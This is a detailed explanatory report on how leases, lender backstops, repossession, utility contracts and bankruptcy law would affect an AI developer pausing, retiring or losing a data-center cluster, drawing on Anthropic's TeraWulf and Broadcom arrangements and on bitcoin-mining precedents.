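Stateline's turbines help power Colossus 2, the data center that houses many of xAI's chips, and Solaris controls both the majority stake in Stateline and the operator. The agreement has a special category for operator spending on an imminent danger to health, safety, property or the environment. That wording fits a gas leak better than a dangerous training run, and it covers spending without giving the operator an express right to cut off a customer.

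### What an SPV's independent director does

SpaceX describes five of its directors as independent, meaning that they meet the stock exchange's test for directors without close ties to the company. An independent director of an SPV, called an independent manager in some LLCs, has a much narrower role. Lenders usually require at least one, mainly so that the SPV can't file for bankruptcy without the consent of someone outside the sponsor's control.

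The independent director of an SPV usually has almost nothing to do. He or she often works for a firm that supplies directors to many SPVs, and may receive occasional reports and sign a few documents a year. A service company or the other managers keep the accounts, collect the rent and pay the lenders. ERCOT's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), which governs an SPV that the Texas grid operator uses to raise money, follows this pattern. It provides for independent managers and has a section on their power to enforce the agreement, but it also has a separate management agreement and a schedule of officers.

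An SPV commonly needs its independent director's consent to merge, dissolve, or change the rules that keep its affairs separate from its sponsor's, as well as to file for bankruptcy. Some agreements also require consent to sell substantially all the assets. A pause is not on that list, and the director would have no authority to order or forbid one. Retiring an SPV's only cluster could require consent if the plan meant selling all the chips or winding up the company.

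In such a vote, the agreement often requires the director to consider the interests of the SPV and its creditors and to disregard those of the sponsor. A developer's argument that the chips were dangerous would matter mainly if the danger exposed the SPV to lawsuits, government orders or loss of insurance. The director would have little reason to refuse a plan that repaid the lenders in full. If the plan left them unpaid, the director could block the dissolution but could not make the developer turn the chips back on.

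## Transferring the capacity to another operator, by consent or on default

A developer that gives up a cluster for safety reasons may care who uses it next. It could try to pass the machines to a government, a rival or an organization that does safety research, but several other companies would have to agree. If it stopped paying, it might have no say in who takes over. Google and Broadcom, which supply Anthropic's TPUs, have negotiated step-in rights over some of the computing Anthropic uses. These rights let a third party cure a default or take the defaulting party's place in the contract.

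### Choosing a successor

A tenant can bring in a new operator in several ways. It can assign its lease to the newcomer, but it usually remains liable if the newcomer doesn't pay. It can keep its lease and sublet the space. If the landlord is willing to release the tenant, the parties can sign a novation, which puts the newcomer in the tenant's place. The newcomer can also buy the tenant. A clause that forbids assignment usually doesn't cover a sale of the tenant's shares, so landlords and lenders often add a change-of-control clause. That clause either requires consent before anyone acquires a majority of the shares or makes the purchase a default.

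A landlord's right to refuse a transfer depends on the wording of the lease. Under New York law, if a commercial lease requires the landlord's consent and says nothing more, the landlord can refuse for any reason. In *Kendall v. Ernest Pestana* (1985), California's Supreme Court held that a landlord with such a lease must have a commercially reasonable objection.

Many leases bar the landlord from unreasonably withholding consent to a transfer. In *American Book Co. v. Yeshiva University Development Foundation* (1969), a landlord bound by this standard rejected Planned Parenthood as a subtenant because it objected to the organization's work. A New York court ruled that the landlord could consider a subtenant's finances and proposed use of the space, but not its own disagreement with the subtenant's views. On that reasoning, a data center landlord could reject a safety institute because it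 had no means of paying, but not because the landlord thought the institute's fears about AI were exaggerated.

Some leases describe a qualified transferee, a type of successor that the landlord accepts in advance. The definition typically sets a minimum net worth or credit rating and requires experience running data centers, and it may exclude the landlord's competitors. Oracle's Michigan leases are looser and usually allow it to sublet without asking the landlord.

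Anthropic would have to deal with many parties to hand over its computing at Lake Mariner, in New York State. TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) sets out the chain of leases. Somerset Operating Company owns the land and leases 43.5 acres to TeraWulf Brookings, which sublets the land to Akela Data, another TeraWulf company. Akela owns the building and leases space in it to Fluidstack, Anthropic's supplier. The filing does not include the leases, so the table shows who would probably have to agree to a transfer.

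| What the new operator needs | Whose agreement Anthropic would probably need |
|---|---|
| Space, power and cooling | Fluidstack, and perhaps Akela and its lenders |
| Google's support for the rent | Google |
| The TPUs | AI XPV Platform, its lenders, and Broadcom as guarantor |
| The model weights | Nobody's, unless Anthropic has pledged them |

Google would care who the successor was because it backs Fluidstack's rent. No party can assign the recognition agreement without the consent of the others, which they may not unreasonably withhold or delay. If Fluidstack assigned its lease with the necessary permission, Google's obligations would continue, so Google could end up supporting a tenant it had not chosen. The lease determines whether Google could veto that tenant.

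A government can afford the rent but may be unable to promise it for long enough. US federal agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not appropriated, and their supply contracts usually let them terminate for convenience, which is the right lenders dislike most. Clifford Chance writes that lenders size their bonds to a lease's initial term, commonly 15 years, and that rating agencies give little or no value to renewals left to the tenant's discretion. An agency that wanted a cluster for two years of safety testing would therefore satisfy the lenders only if the developer, or somebody else with good credit, stayed liable for the rest. (A government that requisitioned the cluster would rely on a statute instead of consent.)

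A nonprofit safety institute would rarely have the income to take on such a lease. A rival AI company would be the easiest successor for a landlord to accept. Meta, which considered taking the space that Oracle and OpenAI gave up in Abilene, could offer strong credit and a long commitment, but it would want to use the machines as heavily as possible. A developer may therefore find it harder to get consent for a more cautious operator.

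The developer can avoid most of these negotiations by keeping its contracts and changing whose work it runs. If Anthropic ran a government institute's experiments on the TPUs it already leases, the institute would not need to take over any lease. A clause against sharing the space might cover institute staff working in the building, but they could log in from elsewhere. Anthropic would still pay the rent and control the capacity, so it could cut the institute off.

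### Google's choices at Lake Mariner

In a recognition agreement, a landlord agrees in advance to accept a different tenant. Google, Fluidstack and Akela signed one on August 13, 2025. It gave Google a way to take over the building and Akela's lenders a much richer company to look to for payment. According to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025), investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion of bonds, although the rating agencies still classed them as junk.

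Google's main options arise if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or fails to pay its rent. A default by Anthropic, which is not a party to the agreement, would not trigger those options. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack could keep the lease for as long as it could pay Akela from other income.

Google can also prevent a default. Akela must notify Google before trying to end the lease. If Google replies within 15 days that it will pay the missing rent, and pays within 30 days of receiving a correct invoice, Fluidstack has not defaulted and remains the tenant. If Google does nothing, or if Fluidstack is insolvent, Akela must send Google a default notice. Google then has a 30-day verification period to check the facts and choose what to do.

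| Google's choice | When Google can make it | What Google pays | Who has the space afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the lease | Always | Fluidstack's arrears and all future rent | Google, as tenant |
| Defer | Fluidstack has missed rent but is not insolvent | Whatever rent Fluidstack misses | Fluidstack |
| Let the lease end | After six years, or if the building is less than half equipped | A termination fee | Akela, with Google as part owner |

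If Google assumes the lease, the three companies have 15 days to sign a novation. If they don't, the agreement treats them as having signed, so Fluidstack could not delay the transfer by refusing to sign. For example, if Google received a default notice on March 1, 2029, it would have to decide by March 31 whether to assume the lease. If it did, it would replace Fluidstack by April 15 at the latest.

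Deferral has no fixed time limit. Akela must try to recover the unpaid rent from Fluidstack, by suing if necessary, and pass the money to Google. If Fluidstack pays everything it owes, it keeps the lease as though it had never defaulted. Deferral ends if Fluidstack becomes insolvent, Google stops paying, or Google decides to end it.

If Google lets the lease end, the termination fee goes into an account arranged with Akela's lenders. Google receives a share of Akela in return:

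Google's share = termination fee ÷ total cost of developing the site

If the fee were $2 billion and the development cost were $4 billion, Google would own half of the company that owns the empty building. Google's payment would also release Fluidstack from everything it owed under the lease. These figures are illustrative because the filed copy omits the schedule that limits the fee.

During the first six years of the lease's initial term, Google must usually assume the lease rather than pay the fee. It can choose the fee only if the equipment in the building could draw less than half of a "Baseline Capacity" in megawatts, a number that the filed copy leaves blank. If the baseline were 300 megawatts, Google would have to take over a building whose racks could draw 200, but could pay the fee to avoid one whose racks could draw only 140. If Google missed the 30-day deadline, it would be treated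 as having assumed the lease on the 200-megawatt building, but as having ended the lease on the 140-megawatt one.

This test depends on how much power the installed racks could use, even if they are switched off. A pause would therefore not release Google, but removing more than half of the racks might. A developer that wanted a building to close for good could make that more likely by removing the chips before Fluidstack defaulted, but Anthropic doesn't own its TPUs and would need the owner's permission.

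Google may be less tightly bound than the six-year rule suggests. The filed text defines the baseline only for the first five years, so the baseline for the sixth is open to dispute. The novation would also give Google a right to end the lease early. The filed copy omits the form of novation, so outsiders can't tell how soon Google could leave or what it would owe, though Akela's lenders are unlikely to have accepted terms that let it leave for a small payment.

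If a pause broke some other promise in Fluidstack's lease, such as a duty to operate the site, Akela would have to give Google 30 days' notice before ending the lease over that breach. Google could then take over the lease or decline without owing a termination fee.

### Twelve months for large customers

Anthropic could lose its place at Lake Mariner if Fluidstack became insolvent, even if Anthropic was paying all its bills. Under the recognition agreement, if Google takes over the lease while a large customer still has equipment in the building, Google must offer that customer a transition period of 12 months, or the rest of the initial term if that is shorter. The customer can use the space during the transition, so it could keep running its models while it looked for another site.

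To qualify for the transition period, a customer must have a contract with Fluidstack for services that need at least 200 megawatts. Anthropic very likely does, since Epoch AI lists 378 megawatts at Lake Mariner. Anyone else who owns the customer's equipment also qualifies, so AI XPV Platform could claim the transition period for the TPUs it leases to Anthropic. The agreement lets qualifying customers and owners enforce Google's promise even though they did not sign it.

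The protection has limits. The customer must sign a separate agreement with Google and normally pay a commercially reasonable rent. Google's representatives may be present when the customer's staff are in the building, and the staff must follow Google's security policies. Anthropic would be running its models on a competitor's premises under these conditions. During the negotiations, which can last up to a month, the customer has a clear right only to remove its property. If Google insisted on that limit, Anthropic would have to stop work there until the two companies reached terms.

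### Broadcom's choice over the chips

The TPUs and the building could end up with different companies, because AI XPV Platform has its own lenders and guarantor. Broadcom's $30 billion backstop takes effect if Anthropic itself defaults. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom can then take over Anthropic's five-year lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

After a sale, the proceeds go first to the senior lenders. If the proceeds don't cover what they are owed, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a limit. The junior lenders receive only what is left after the senior lenders are repaid. Suppose the vehicle owed $26 billion to senior lenders and $4 billion to junior ones when Anthropic defaulted. If the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $11 billion and the junior lenders would get nothing. If they sold for $28 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the junior lenders would recover half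 of their money.

Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, found a $29 billion limit on Broadcom's payments in the company's June 2026 quarterly report. The press had estimated $30 billion to $31 billion. Broadcom's exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. The $29 billion does not account for what Broadcom could recover by using or selling the racks, and none of the companies' filings gives a resale value for them. If used TPUs sold badly, Broadcom would bear much of the loss, so it has a strong reason to find a paying user for the racks.

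Broadcom does not train frontier models. Google, which designed the chips and already runs many of them, would be an obvious customer. Other customers could come from the financing platform that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend to support more than 20 gigawatts of equipment for AI labs, including OpenAI, through 2028.

If Anthropic and Fluidstack both defaulted, Google might hold the lease on the building while Broadcom controlled the racks inside it. Google could then buy the racks. The recognition agreement covers a similar case, in which Google buys equipment covered by a separate site access agreement and Fluidstack must give it four months to remove that equipment. Google might therefore move TPUs to one of its own data centers, where the computing would continue, and leave the Lake Mariner building partly empty.

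*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a second arrangement between Broadcom and Anthropic, based on contracts that Anthropic published for its stock market listing. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment directly from Broadcom. Anthropic can cover the quarterly fees by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow in a year to about $1.09 billion at the lower rate and $1.14 billion at the higher one.

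The higher rate implies that Anthropic can keep issuing notes after at least some breaches. So if a pause cut its income, Anthropic might not miss a chip payment under this lease, though it would owe its supplier more afterwards. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the price per pod of chips, so it is uncertain how long the notes could cover its payments during a pause.

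### Backstops in Kentucky and Texas

At Hawesville, Kentucky, Anthropic will rent directly from TeraWulf, with no cloud company between them. TeraWulf announced on November 4 that Google had signed three credit support agreements for the site (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*). Anthropic's leases there run for 20 years and cover three buildings with about 401 megawatts. Unlike at Lake Mariner, a missed payment by Anthropic would itself breach the lease that Google supports.

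TeraWulf filed a form of the credit support agreement for Kentucky. During the first six years of Google's support, Google must keep backing a lease if its TPU pods there could use 50 percent or more of the power set aside for Anthropic's machines. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, this test counts only Google's chips, so Google might be free to stop backing the lease on a building that Anthropic had filled with another company's processors. A similar test in the Lake Mariner agreement counts any equipment.

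Google's support for each lease starts only when that lease's last data hall is ready. TeraWulf expects to deliver the halls in stages from late 2027 through the second quarter of 2028. Faisal (2026), in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*, writes that the support ends after Anthropic has kept a solid investment-grade rating for three months. TeraWulf expects Anthropic to reach that point in 2028. If that forecast is right, Google might support these 20-year leases for only a few months, and the six-year rule would hardly matter.

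But Blackstone has told investors that Anthropic may not get an investment-grade rating straight after its listing. If Anthropic's finances were weaker than expected, the support would last longer and a default would be more likely. So Google's takeover rights would tend to survive in the cases where Google might need them.

If Anthropic defaulted after the support ended, TeraWulf would have to find a replacement tenant on the open market. The site's electricity supply should make that easier. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, the transmission lines of a retired aluminum smelter will serve Justified DataPower, not Anthropic, so a new tenant could probably use the same connection without taking over a power contract from Anthropic.

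Google is also supporting a data center and power project for Anthropic at Hubbard, Texas. According to Quartz (2026), the financing includes a $14 billion bridge loan, temporary borrowing until longer-term finance is in place. Google limited its support to the minimum the lenders required and is expected to receive about 20 percent of the project's equity in return. Forkast reports that Google's guarantees cover billions of dollars in commitments to rent the site and buy power. Broadcom is financing the chips separately.

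Google would own part of the Hubbard venture even if no one defaulted. Its stake might give it a vote on a sale or a new lease, depending on the venture's agreement. A guarantee alone would only require Google to pay. Whether Google could also replace Anthropic as the tenant depends on contracts that do not appear to be public.

### Would a supplier keep the machines running?

Brinsa argues that these backstops begin to look like ownership when AI revenue arrives late. If that is right, a developer that defaulted in order to shut down a cluster might only hand it to a supplier that would keep it running. This is plausible for a fully equipped building at Lake Mariner during the first six years, when Google would have to become the tenant. But the published contract requires Google to pay rent and does not itself require Google to use the chips.

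The Kentucky leases average about $950 million a year, or roughly $2.4 million per megawatt. If Google had to pay that rent, it would have strong financial reasons to use the buildings, because leaving them idle would save only the cost of electricity, chips and staff. It would probably use the space if it had work worth more than those costs.

A takeover, like a repossession, would defeat a shutdown meant to reduce total AI computing, but not one meant only to stop a dangerous run of Anthropic's own. If Google shared Anthropic's concern, the takeover might even prolong the pause, because Google could more easily afford to keep the building idle.

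Google might also prefer to keep Anthropic in business. Cape Fear Advisors puts Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly 14 percent. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $200 billion on Google Cloud over five years, more than 40 percent of the cloud revenue that customers have promised Google. At Lake Mariner, Google could protect those interests by choosing deferral and paying the missing rent. Fluidstack would stay in the building, and Anthropic could stay if Fluidstack allowed it. Google could then be funding a pause, though it might demand something in return, such as a restart date.

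A default while a site was under construction would be less likely to move computing to Google, because Google's lease support would not have started. In Kentucky, TeraWulf and its lenders bear the construction-stage risk on a project that Moadel says will cost $4 billion to $4.5 billion. They could look for another tenant or leave the buildings unfinished. An early default is therefore more likely to prevent new computing from coming online, especially if other developers are also cutting back.

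The outcome could also change late in a lease. Anthropic leases its TPUs for five years, while Google must normally take over a well-equipped Lake Mariner building for six. If the first racks had been removed and not replaced, Google might be able to pay the fee instead of taking over the building. It would then own part of an empty building and want a tenant, but the site might stay unused for a long time if demand for AI computing had collapsed.

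### What the new operator would not get

Google's right to take over a building and Broadcom's right to take over or sell the racks do not give either company Anthropic's model weights, the training data, the software Anthropic wrote, its customer contracts or the services of its staff. After a takeover, Google could therefore run its own models in the building, but it could run Claude only if Anthropic had given it permission under another contract.

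Storage devices in the racks might still hold copies of the weights. Owning a storage device does not give a company the right to use the trade secrets on it, but physical possession would make theft easier. Anthropic could reduce that risk by encrypting the files, copying them to another site and erasing the originals before it left. Erasing data would not damage the chips, so the lenders would have little reason to object. The risk would be greater if Anthropic lost access abruptly, because it might be unable to erase anything remotely once the network connection was down.

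Because Anthropic would keep its weights, a supplier that took over one cluster could not stop Anthropic from running the same model elsewhere. Similarly, a creditor that opposed a training run for safety reasons could take away the chips at one site, but Anthropic could resume the run on other chips if it had enough of them and had saved its progress.

A developer that chose to hand a cluster to a safety institute would also have to decide whether to include the model. The institute would need the weights, or at least access to the running model, to study a danger the developer had found. The developer could provide either without transferring a lease, and the institute could do the research on other suitable computers. If the main purpose were to study the model, the developer might not need to hand over the cluster.

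## How creditors, landlords and utilities could switch the machines off

A developer could also lose a cluster that it wants to keep running. Its landlord might default on a mortgage, the company that owns the chips might default on a loan, or a utility might cut off the power over someone else's unpaid bill. The table lists the main ways this could happen. It assumes that the borrower or tenant has not filed for bankruptcy, because a filing halts most of them.

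| Route | Who starts it | Court order | How fast it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting pledged shares in the SPV | The SPV's lenders | No | Days or weeks after a default |
| Repossessing or disabling chips | The chip lenders | Only if someone resists | Days with cooperation, otherwise weeks or months |
| Foreclosing on the building | The building's lenders | Depends on the state | About three weeks in Texas, often over a year in New York |
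| Appointing a receiver | Usually a lender | Yes | Days in an emergency |
| Ending the lease | The landlord | Usually, if the tenant won't leave | Weeks or months |
| Cutting off the power | The utility | No | Ten days' notice in one Kentucky contract |

### Taking over the company that owns the site

Lenders to an SPV often take a pledge of its shares as well as its property. After a default, and after giving any notice the contract requires, they can vote those shares, dismiss the managers and appoint their own. To sell the shares, they must also give reasonable notice of the sale, and ten days is normally enough.

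A lender used this power in 2022 against Compute North, which ran data centers for bitcoin miners. Miners earn new coins by running specialized computers, so, like AI companies, they depend on expensive chips and large amounts of electricity. Coulby (2022) gave the bankruptcy court the company's account in *Declaration of Harold Coulby, Chief Financial Officer and Treasurer of the Debtors*.

Generate Lending took control of two Compute North data centers, at Kearney, Nebraska, and Wolf Hollow, Texas, in 32 days without a court order. It was owed about $101 million on the sites. On July 22 it alleged 19 events of default. Compute North had not missed a payment and disputed the notice. On August 12, after the two sides failed to agree on a truce, Generate voted the shares pledged as collateral to put its own managers in charge of the company that owned both sites. On August 23 those managers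 agreed to change the loan in Generate's favor, with an effective interest rate of 23 percent on some new advances. The same day, Compute North learned that Generate had restricted its access to bank accounts holding $23.6 million.

The machines kept running when Compute North filed for bankruptcy in September. Kearney was fully online at the time, and Compute North's staff were still operating both sites under management contracts. Generate then bought Compute North's stake in the sites for $5 million in cash plus the sites' liabilities. CoinDesk's *Lender Generate Capital to Buy Bankrupt Bitcoin Miner Compute North's Stake* (2022) put the sites at 400 megawatts in total. According to The Block's *Bankrupt mining provider Compute North sells assets to its former lender*, nobody else made a qualifying bid.

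This kind of takeover doesn't end a tenant's lease, because the same company is still the landlord. But the new managers could break the lease and pay damages, and a customer with a weak contract might not be owed any. Compute North's usual contract let it switch off customers' machines whenever electricity cost more than an agreed price. It also gave Compute North a claim on the machines as security and gave customers no right to leave early. Customers could also lose money they had paid in advance. The American Bankruptcy Institute relays a report that Compute North held $50 million in deposits from one customer, Marathon Digital, when it failed.

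### Taking or disabling the chips

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs loans secured by equipment. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*, lets a lender respond to a default by either taking the equipment away or making it unusable in place and selling it from there. A chip lender could therefore lawfully disable a cluster without removing it. The statute does not require a warning first, though the loan agreement may.

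The lender can act without a court order only if it avoids a "breach of the peace". Courts generally find a breach if the lender breaks into a locked building or ignores someone who objects, so a data center's guards could probably stop a repossession by refusing entry. NCS Credit's *Your UCC Filing Provides You with the Right of Repossession* describes a Michigan case in which judges found no breach after a landlord had the locks changed. But that landlord controlled the building. Chip lenders usually don't, so before lending they often get the landlord's written permission to enter.

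If the operator still refuses, the lender has to go to court. In New York, where Anthropic's Lake Mariner site is, a creditor that wants the sheriff to seize goods before trial must normally post security worth at least twice their value. Posting that much would be very expensive when the chips are worth billions of dollars.

Borrowers often hand over the machines voluntarily. Core Scientific's *Form 10-Q* (2023) records that the bitcoin miner gave its lender NYDIG the machines securing a $38.6 million loan, and NYDIG canceled the debt. A court approved the deal on February 26, 2023, and the last machines shipped by the end of March. Stronghold, another miner, gave NYDIG 26,200 machines to clear a $67 million debt, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. AI racks would probably take longer to move because technicians must disconnect their cooling and network connections.

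If the owner of the chips defaults on its loan while the developer is still paying rent, the lender can take over as owner but must generally respect the lease. Article 9 gives this protection to a business that leased equipment in the ordinary way from a company in the business of leasing it. An SPV created for a single deal may not count as such a company, so a developer would be safer with the lender's written promise to respect the lease. A cloud customer doesn't lease the chips and could not rely on this rule.

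### Foreclosing on the building

Foreclosure is a forced sale of mortgaged property to repay a loan. In Texas, a lender can usually hold a public auction after 21 days' notice without going to court, but in New York it must sue.

S&P Global (2026) found a deed of trust, which works much like a mortgage, for a $4.5 billion line of credit at Project Jupiter in New Mexico. The county owns the site and leases it back to the project, so a buyer at foreclosure might acquire the lease but not the land.

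If a landlord's lender forecloses, a tenant could lose its lease, because a lease signed after the mortgage usually ranks below it. The buyer would not usually get the tenant's chips, and the sale itself wouldn't turn them off. Tenants protect their leases with a non-disturbance agreement, in which the lender promises to honor the lease after a foreclosure as long as the tenant is not in default, and the tenant agrees to accept the buyer as its new landlord. An AI developer that withheld rent during a pause could lose this protection.

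A non-disturbance agreement binds only the lender that signed it. If the building's lender signed one, the chip lender could still take the racks and the utility could still cut the power. An agreement with Fluidstack would not automatically protect its subtenant, Anthropic.

### Putting a receiver in charge

A court can appoint a receiver, usually at a lender's request, to take control of property and preserve its value. Receivers normally collect the rent, pay the bills and keep a building open, but a receiver who thought a data center was losing money could ask the judge for permission to close it. The tenant could object, and a developer that considered its own cluster dangerous could give the same judge its evidence.

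Appointing a receiver may also prevent the borrower from using bankruptcy to stop its lenders. In March 2026 a bankruptcy court in Tennessee dismissed a filing by the whiskey company Uncle Nearest, holding that only the receiver could decide to file, according to DLA Piper's *Receivership Order precludes whiskey maker's effort to obtain bankruptcy relief* (2026). Duane Morris' *Bankruptcy Court Holds That Receivership Order Divests Debtor's Manager of Authority* (2026) also reports a ruling that a receivership order had removed a manager's power to file. An SPV's owner that wanted bankruptcy protection might therefore have to file before the lender got a receivership order.

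### Ending the lease and locking the doors

A landlord that wants a tenant out must usually give notice of the breach and wait for the time the lease allows to fix it. If the tenant stays, the landlord normally asks a court to evict it. In New York, a landlord claiming unpaid rent must first give a 14-day written demand, and even an uncontested eviction is likely to take more than a month. Unless the lease changes the rules, Texas lets a commercial landlord change the locks on a tenant that is behind on rent, but the tenant gets a new key once it pays.

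To stop a training run, a landlord who changed the locks would also have to cut the power or the network connection, because the developer's engineers could keep controlling the machines remotely. Texas generally forbids landlords from interrupting electricity that a tenant buys directly from a utility, but many data center tenants get their power through the landlord.

A tenant that pays its rent and keeps its other promises gives the landlord no grounds to end the lease. A subtenant is less secure, because its right to the space usually ends with the main tenant's lease. It needs its own agreement with the landlord, or something like the 12-month transition that Google promised large customers at Lake Mariner.

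### Cutting off the power

Utilities can move faster than most creditors. TeraWulf (2026) gave Kentucky officials a copy of the power contract for Hawesville, where Anthropic will rent three buildings. The customer is Justified DataPower, a TeraWulf subsidiary, and the suppliers are two electricity cooperatives, Kenergy and Big Rivers. State regulators were still reviewing the contract in August 2026.

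Bills fall due on the 20th of each month. If one is late, Kenergy can disconnect the site after ten days' written notice, so a missed payment on July 20 could lead to disconnection on July 31. Justified DataPower must also provide security equal to twice its highest expected monthly bill. If its outstanding bills exceed that amount, Big Rivers can bill it daily for the excess, with payment due the next business day. If Justified DataPower misses one of those payments, Kenergy can cut the power without further notice.

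The cooperatives' staff may not enter the data center, but they may enter the substation, so Anthropic could not stop a disconnection by keeping them out of its buildings. In a severe grid emergency, the cooperatives can also cut the site's power before that of most other customers, even if the site has paid every bill.

Anthropic did not sign this contract. It could pay its rent in full and still lose power because Justified DataPower had not paid Kenergy. Its lease might let it pay the electricity bill itself, but the lease is not public. TeraWulf's lenders would also have good reason to pay. The cooperatives have agreed to sign customary agreements with the lenders. Such agreements usually give lenders notice of a missed payment and time to make it.

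If a receiver appointed at the lenders' request was still in charge of Justified DataPower after 60 days, the cooperatives could end the contract on ten days' notice. The lenders would probably want to reach an agreement with the cooperatives about termination before asking for a receiver.

A pause in training would reduce the electricity bill proportionally less than it reduced electricity use, because several charges are based on at least the site's full 482 megawatts, even if it draws much less. If nobody paid those charges, the pause could lead to the whole site losing power, including machines that were serving customers.

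### How Celsius's machines went dark

The best-documented switch-off of a large customer came in January 2023, when Core Scientific shut down the tens of thousands of bitcoin-mining machines it ran for Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that had filed for bankruptcy the previous July. Electricity prices had risen, and after its filing Celsius refused to pay the extra power charges that Core passed on. Core argued that its contract made Celsius responsible for them, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The Block's *Core Scientific wants Celsius to pay its mining bills amid bankruptcy process* reported in October 2022 that Celsius had replied that the charges were improper and that Core had installed the machines late.

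Core kept the machines on while the two companies argued in court. In December it filed for bankruptcy itself, then asked the judge in its own case for permission to abandon the contracts. According to a summary of the request by ElevenFlo, which tracks bankruptcy cases, Core said it was hosting 37,536 Celsius machines, was owed about $7.8 million and was losing another $28,840 a day. It expected to earn about $2 million more a month by using the space for other customers or its own machines.

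By then Celsius no longer objected. "We've agreed that they can turn off our rigs effective today," its lawyer Chris Koenig told the court on January 3, as quoted by Unchained. Celsius had until March 18 to remove the machines at its own expense, according to Blockworks' *Core Scientific To Switch Off Celsius' Miners, Freeing Space for Other Clients*. It put 20,000 of them into storage while it looked for new sites, according to The Block's *Celsius to store 20,000 mining machines, remains optimistic about new hosting sites*.

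The shutdown came almost six months after Celsius filed for bankruptcy, with Celsius's consent and a judge's approval, so the case is weak evidence that a host can safely cut off a customer on its own authority. Celsius and Core Scientific also kept fighting over money until September 2023. Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2023) describes their settlement, in which Celsius agreed to pay $14 million in cash and release its claims under the hosting contracts in exchange for an unfinished Core data center in Texas.

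### When creditors would want the machines off

Creditors usually want a cluster to keep earning money. After NYDIG took over machines from the bitcoin miner Greenidge, it paid Greenidge to keep running them. But a creditor may prefer a shutdown if electricity costs more than the machines earn, another tenant would pay more, or the chips are worth more elsewhere.

High power prices are a much smaller threat to AI clusters than to bitcoin miners. TeraWulf expects a 3 percent tax on Hawesville's electricity to raise about $7 million a year, which implies an annual power bill of roughly $233 million. Anthropic's rent there will average about $950 million a year, excluding the chips. Electricity would have to become about four times as expensive to match the rent alone. If the tenant stopped paying, though, the owner might not want to pay for any power beyond what the building needed.

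Core had a reason to remove Celsius because another tenant might pay more. An AI developer's landlord could do the same only if it could lawfully end the existing contract, so the risk is greatest for a developer already in default. A lender with chips as collateral may also want to sell them quickly because they are losing value. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Financing and Litigation Risks* predicts disputes over the value of GPUs for that reason. In either case, the computing would probably stop only until the new tenant moved in or the chips reached their buyer.

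Machines can also be switched off while they are still covering their running costs. In November 2022, two special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) belonging to the crypto miner Iris Energy missed loan payments. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Crypto firm Iris Energy defaults on some of its debts*, their machines made about $2 million a month in gross profit, but the SPVs owed their lender $7 million a month. After the lender sent a default notice, other Iris companies stopped hosting the machines, which all went offline. The same could happen to an AI developer if one company in its group owned the chips and another owned the building.

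### Model weights on seized servers

As with a supplier's takeover, a creditor that seizes servers gains no right to the model weights on them unless the developer has separately pledged the weights. A claim on equipment covers only the hardware and built-in software such as firmware. A creditor that knowingly copied and used the weights would probably be liable for misappropriating a trade secret.

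Whether the creditor could read the weights depends partly on how it took over the machines. While a model is running, its weights are in the chips' working memory, which loses its contents when the power is cut. Copies on storage drives survive, though encryption can protect them. Taking over the machines while they are running could be riskier than cutting the power, because a new operator with administrator access might be able to copy the weights from memory.

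A creditor could also end up holding drives that contain customers' prompts and documents, which the developer may have promised to keep confidential. Even if the creditor made no such promise, privacy and data security laws might restrict what it could do with the data.

The bitcoin cases offer little guidance on stored data, because mining machines store almost nothing of value. But when Core sold a site to Celsius, it kept its software, databases and trade secrets, and gave Celsius only a limited license to use certain materials. A developer could ask its chip lender for a similar exclusion and the right to remove the storage drives before anyone took the racks.

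## What bankruptcy would do to a paused or retired cluster

A bankruptcy filing halts most of the creditor actions described so far, so it can leave a paused cluster in place for months after the money has run out. Everything the company owns becomes an "estate", which the managers must now run for the benefit of creditors under a judge's supervision. In chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the existing managers usually stay while the company reorganizes or sells its business. In chapter 7, a trustee takes over and sells the assets.

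### Who may file

A company normally files for bankruptcy because its board or owners vote to. Creditors can also force it into bankruptcy if it is generally not paying its debts. If the company has 12 or more creditors, three with undisputed claims must join the petition. If it has fewer, as an SPV may, one can be enough. A lender whose collateral fully covers its loan can't force a bankruptcy alone.

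Lenders want an SPV to be bankruptcy-remote, meaning unlikely to file for bankruptcy even if its sponsor fails. They limit it to one business, restrict its other debts, and require an independent director's vote before it can file. They rely on a vote because American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise never to file.

The independent director's vote may not keep the SPV out of bankruptcy. In 2009 the mall owner General Growth Properties took many of its property companies into chapter 11. According to the law firm Goodwin (2009), some had strong cash flow and had never defaulted, and General Growth had replaced their independent directors just before filing. Their lenders called this bad faith, but Judge Allan Gropper let the cases continue. Ropes & Gray (2009), another law firm, explains that he allowed the managers of each solvent company to consider the interests of the whole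 group. Bloomberg Law's *Blocking Director May Not Prevent Bankruptcy Remote Entity From Filing Bankruptcy* quotes his finding that the independent managers had no duty to prevent a filing. On that reasoning, if CoreWeave failed, it might take the SPV behind its $3.1 billion loan into bankruptcy too, even if both of the SPV's customers were paying.

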